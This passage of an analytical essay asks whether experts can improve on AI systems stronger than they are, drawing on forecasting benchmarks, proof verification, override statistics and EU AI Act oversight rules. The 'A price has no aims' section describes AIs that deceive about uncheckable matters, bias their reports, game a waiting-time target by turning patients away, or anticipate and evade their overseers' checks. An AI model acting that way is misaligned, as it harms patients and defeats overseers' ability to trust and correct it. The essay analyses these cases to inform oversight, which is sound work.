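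More general systems may well do better, since they can use written explanations and check their own work in ways KataGo can't. If they find every flaw that people can describe, step 4 will be true of them. But KataGo's results show that a high average score isn't enough to establish that they do. Developers would need to let capable people search for errors, with help from other AIs, and see whether those people still find any.

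### Answers that nobody marks

Each trading day provides a new test of a share price, and every game of Go produces a result that can be used to judge a program's play. Many of the answers people want from an AI can't be checked that quickly, or at all. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a government may wait ten years to learn whether a research programme was worth funding.

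A system is less likely to be efficient when its feedback is poor, because it has less chance to learn from its mistakes. Even perfect scoring can leave gaps in what it learns. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later Go research, KataGo's developer explains that rings of stones are too rare in the program's games against itself for it to learn them well.

The same comment discusses another trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The trick works because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. The rule matters in far fewer than one position in 100. When the developer changed it where it did matter, KataGo's predictions stayed the same, because the program had learned to ignore a rule that almost never affected the result.

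When nobody can observe outcomes, developers may train an AI on people's ratings of its answers, and the AI can then learn the raters' mistakes. If overseers make the same mistakes, their errors will be more closely correlated with the AI's, and their opinions will deserve less weight.

Overseers also find it harder to learn which of their corrections work. In the earlier example, an overseer needed 43 independent cases with known answers to expect clear evidence that their opinion added something. If only one case in 50 gets a reliable answer, the overseer must review about 2,150 cases to collect 43 answers. If each answer takes five years, the developer will probably have replaced the AI by then.

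Defenders of the comparison can point out that human experts also get slow feedback. A doctor who never learns what happened to patients isn't especially qualified to correct an AI that never learned it either. The AI may even have an advantage if it can apply lessons from subjects where answers are easy to check. So although slow feedback is a reason to doubt the AI's efficiency, it doesn't justify trusting the overseer more.

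### A price has no aims

An AI may choose plans as well as make forecasts, so its overseers may have to ask what a plan is meant to achieve. Fund managers never face that question with a share price, and markets offer no good comparison for choosing plans. As Arbital notes, nobody knows how to spend $100 million to set up a market that would design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a person could suggest.

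Yudkowsky uses a separate idea, instrumental efficiency, for plans. An AI is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if the person can't think of a plan that would achieve the AI's goals better than the AI's own plan. The AI's plan may still fail to achieve what the person wants.

Suppose a hospital's AI is meant to reduce the average wait for treatment, which is ten weeks. It could cut the wait to seven weeks by opening clinics in the evening, or to five by turning away patients with complicated conditions. It chooses the second plan, and no human can think of one that shortens the wait more. The hospital's managers should still reject the plan, because they want to treat those patients. They can know to reject it without being better than the AI at predicting waiting times.

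This gives overseers a useful role that fund managers don't have, but also a harder problem, because a record of accurate forecasts can't show what an AI is trying to do. Suppose two AIs each answer 99% of checkable questions correctly. One is always honest, and the other would mislead people about something they couldn't check if that served its goals. The overseer couldn't tell them apart by asking any number of further checkable questions of the same kind.

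A different aim can also put predictable errors into an AI's answers. Let P be the AI's honest best estimate and d the amount by which it shifts the answer it reports. The error in the reported answer P + d is then

X − (P + d) = (X − P) − d.

Even if an overseer can't predict the error in an AI's best estimate, they can improve its answer if they can predict how far the answer differs from that estimate. For example, they might know that an AI overstates its own success rate by ten percentage points, and subtract ten. The proof that every correction makes an efficient predictor worse doesn't apply, because it assumes the AI reports its best estimate.

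A sufficiently capable AI may understand what people want better than they could explain it, but it could still pursue something else. More worryingly, a capable AI with the wrong aims could predict what its overseers would check and do something they didn't expect. Overseers would then be worse off than fund managers, since a market price may be wrong but isn't chosen to evade the people who study it.

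Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply, which is why they don't recommend deferring to a superintelligence. They conclude that nobody should build one while it might have goals that conflict with ours.

A commenter on Arbital prefers to compare AI with organisations, which also have abilities and goals that differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve. The commenter thinks giving AI the right aims is much more important than doing the same for organisations, but expects many of the solutions to work for both.

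## What can experts usefully do when they oversee a stronger AI?

Experts can check work that is easier to verify than to produce, and they can correct the kinds of error they have seen an AI make. They have much less reason to replace the AI's answer with their own judgement if nobody has recorded whether such changes help. In forecasting, the closest parallel to fund management, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people, and the two may still improve each other's estimates.

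### AI and the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who named them, compares them with AI in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Epoch AI notes that the AI systems can't have seen the answers in training, because they make their predictions before anybody knows the outcomes.

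By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting sites, which often need judgement about one-off events.

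In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores as of the autumn of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose language models. Someone who was always certain and always right would score 100, and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.097.

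"Indistinguishable" here means that the tests found no clear difference in accuracy, though the data were noisy enough to hide a small one. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

The bigger weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that today's AI systems answer completely different questions, and the institute confirmed this to him. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI, but this criticism is correct.

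Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also points out that AI systems may be copying market prices, which would make them look accurate whenever the prices are accurate, even if they had worked nothing out themselves. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current market price for a question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

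The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering them. Metaculus has been running a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

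| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation between questions, but four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, so adding weaker forecasters lowered the AI team's score.

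Hatch respects the Pros but says they aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, so this isn't quite the contest he wants. Still, it removes his main objection to ForecastBench and gives much the same result. Some forecasters have changed their minds too. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the public rankings support him. An AI system was leading Metaculus's summer tournament on 20 August, although forecasters on the site had given an AI only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

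### What people can still add

If a person and an AI are equally accurate, the best way to combine their forecasts is to average them. This reduces the squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 25%. Byun and Wilder measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 models on ForecastBench, at which the reduction would be only 2%. How much an overseer can contribute therefore depends heavily on this correlation, even when they are as accurate as the AI.

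ForecastBench also closely parallels the fund record, because its questions from forecasting sites come with a price or crowd estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters, human and AI, that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough finished questions, 442 were less accurate than the price they had been shown. None was reliably more accurate after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

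A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still know something the price doesn't reflect. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tested for this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions. Leading language models added almost no information to the price between 2024 and 2026, while superforecasters added far more. The comparison is tentative because it depends on a single round of human forecasts. If it holds, superforecasters could improve the forecasts of an AI that is as accurate as they are. This fits the view in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that people and AI should work together.

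People may also help by clarifying the question. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster noticed that the question could mean two things and answered 5% to 10%, depending on the reading. Nobody can tell yet whether her forecast was better than theirs. But one of the AI forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, so an overseer who spotted such an ambiguity could easily afford to fix the wording and run it again.

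It isn't clear how long people will have something to add. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is more optimistic about AI but still estimates only a modest improvement. Where a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, an AI close to the limit of possible accuracy would give it about 54% to 62% on average.

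A low limit on how accurately events can be predicted would not necessarily help overseers. If an AI had used everything that could be known about an event, its remaining errors would be pure chance. Nobody could predict them, so the AI would be efficient relative even to people who were almost as accurate. In a field with a lot of unavoidable error, a small gap in skill could therefore be enough for efficiency, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect it only where the gap is large, as in chess.

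### Mistakes that people can see coming

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

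Anyone who had noticed this pattern could have raised the estimates, as the farmer subtracts a degree from the weather forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have done better than superforecasters on such questions. Some forecasting experts doubt that there is a special problem here, and AI forecasters may learn to correct it.

AI has also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tests from around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. These questions matter to overseers because people usually want advice about what would happen if they chose one policy over another.

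Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The research company Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions on many subjects, and calls the result a hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its more capable successor, Carbon.

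These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, it would answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly and decline to answer 164, so about 28% of the answers it gave would be wrong. With the same 600 correct answers and a rate of 11%, it would give only 44 wrong answers, or about 7% of the answers it gave.

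GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than all but one other model, but it still guesses. An overseer who knows its record can expect it to state too many obscure claims with confidence, even without knowing which are false. The overseer can look up the claims that matter most, and an expert in the subject may recognise some mistakes immediately. In this way, people can realistically improve the work of a system with far more knowledge than they have.

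### How much should experts doubt themselves?

Yudkowsky advises people dealing with a far stronger system to doubt their own analysis first. In his Arbital article, he says that people who claim to improve on an efficient system's estimates deserve at least as much scepticism as an uncle who boasts that he predicted a rise in General Motors' shares.

Most systems fall well short of that standard. One commenter on the page estimates that when Google Maps suggests a route that looks stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. If wrongly ignoring the directions is as bad as wrongly following them, 40% is too low to justify ignoring them. But if following a bad route would make the driver miss a flight, while ignoring a good one would waste ten minutes, 40% is easily high enough, even though the route is probably fine.

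The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised the earlier objection, on the same page, that an AI can be dangerous or valuable while smarter than people in only some ways. He also thinks assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he is willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. He doesn't explain why this helps, but presumably a designer could then rely on the AI to understand anything a graduate would.

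According to a reply defending the article, efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and the concept is a quick answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will overlook a strategy they can think of themselves. That is a fair point about a hypothetical superintelligence, but Christiano's distinction is more useful for today's systems, because an expert can defer to an AI on most questions while learning where it tends to fail. Even if an AI were completely efficient, its aims might not be acceptable.

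### Checking an answer instead of predicting it

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and see that they are right. The checker doesn't need to be as good at arithmetic as whoever found the numbers, or to have any idea of the answer beforehand.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a more impressive case. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes the original map. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map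 that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

Disproving this requires a map with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place. No other map can undo such a map, because it would have to send one point back to two. By July 2026, mathematicians had a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's AI model Fable. A checker can calculate the determinant, put the two points into the formulas and compare the results. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

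A long proof is harder to check by hand, but a computer can do most of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI can write every step of a proof. A small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the previous ones and the basic rules of mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI (2026) published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

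Experts still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means. A careless definition can make a theorem trivial. For example, any claim about "every whole number above 5 and below 3" is true because there are no such numbers. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes skill, but it is far less work than following the whole proof.

Even when an AI's answers already reflect everything its overseers know, they can still find errors by checking, because checking gives them new information. Someone who multiplies two proposed factors and gets the wrong number knows that the answer is wrong, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. A fund manager can't verify a share price this way and must wait to see what happens to it.

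Experts can often check an AI's claim that something exists, even when they couldn't check a claim that it doesn't. If an AI finds a delivery route of less than 500 miles, a dispatcher can add up the distances, but may have no practical way to confirm the AI's claim that no shorter route exists. Likewise, a programmer can confirm a reported security flaw by triggering it, but can't confirm in the same way that a large program has no flaws. Tests help with ordinary software, although they show only that it works in the cases tested.

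Experts have no quick way to check a bail decision, a plan for a new policy or a forecast of whether a war will start next year. They can check parts of the reasoning, such as whether the sources exist and the sums add up, but an argument can pass these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion. The best use of an expert's time is often to ask the AI for an answer in a form that somebody can check, such as a calculation with its data or a diagnosis with a test that could rule it out.

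### Keeping score of the overseer

Where no quick check exists, organisations can measure overseers much as investors measure fund managers, with the AI's original answer as the benchmark. Each time an overseer changes that answer, the organisation records both versions and the reason for the change, then compares them once the right answer is known. The organisation should include overseers who have since left in its results, because dropping the unsuccessful ones would create the same survivorship bias that inflated average returns in early fund studies.

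Take yes-or-no answers, where an override is right exactly when the AI was wrong. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, an overseer has to be right in more than half of their overrides to help. Suppose an overseer is right 55% of the time. The number of overrides needed to distinguish this from 50%, using the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.5)]²

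= [(0.98 + 0.42) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The two square roots measure how much luck affects each override, first if the overseer has no skill and then if they are right 55% of the time. The 1.96 sets how far from 50% a result must be to count as significant, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for the 55% overseer to reach significance four times out of five. The record can be much shorter if the overseer is right more often than that.

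| Share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Even 780 overrides could take a long time to collect. An overseer who changes 2% of the AI's answers would have to review about 39,000 cases to reach 780, and the developer might replace the AI before the overseer finishes.

Organisations can learn faster whether overseers add something if the overseers give a numerical estimate in every case, preferably before they see the AI's. In the earlier example, with typical errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.2, about 87 cases would give an 80% chance of showing that the overseer adds something. Counting overrides leaves out the cases where the overseer agreed with the AI, and gives narrow and wide disagreements the same weight.

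The share of overrides that are right also doesn't measure how much they are worth. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 answers and changes 200 of them, 120 correctly and 80 wrongly, which removes 40 errors overall. At the earlier prices of $20 a review and $10,000 an error, the overseer has prevented $400,000 of harm at a cost of $200,000. The $400,000 resembles a fund's value added before fees, and the $200,000 left after subtracting the cost of the reviews is the gain to everybody else.

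A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it, and a court that detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Where the stakes are low enough, the bank could follow the AI's answer in a random sample of the cases where the AI and the overseer disagree, then compare the results with the cases where it followed the overseer. Planting known errors among the AI's answers gives quicker feedback on what an overseer notices, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

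### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee an algorithm but don't require a record of this kind. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes some systems used in hiring, lending and policing as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

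Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers' changes improve the results. An overseer could meet all of Article 14's conditions and still make the results worse, as the bail judges usually did when they rejected their risk score, even though they understood it and had the power to reject it.

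For systems that identify people from features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on it. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the same resemblances fool them both, both could confirm 20%.

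Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they depend on oversight that research suggests people can't reliably provide. He also thinks the policies can make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

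Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. A log of overrides, or a trial with the people who will do the overseeing, could supply much of the evidence about oversight.

The strongest reason to keep some legal duties, even without evidence that overseers improve on the AI's predictions, is that some of their work doesn't require them to predict better than the AI. Someone has to hear an appeal from a person who was refused a loan, and to switch off a system that is working from the wrong patient's records. A law could therefore guarantee a right of appeal and a way to stop the system, but require such evidence before letting overseers routinely replace the system's answers with their own.
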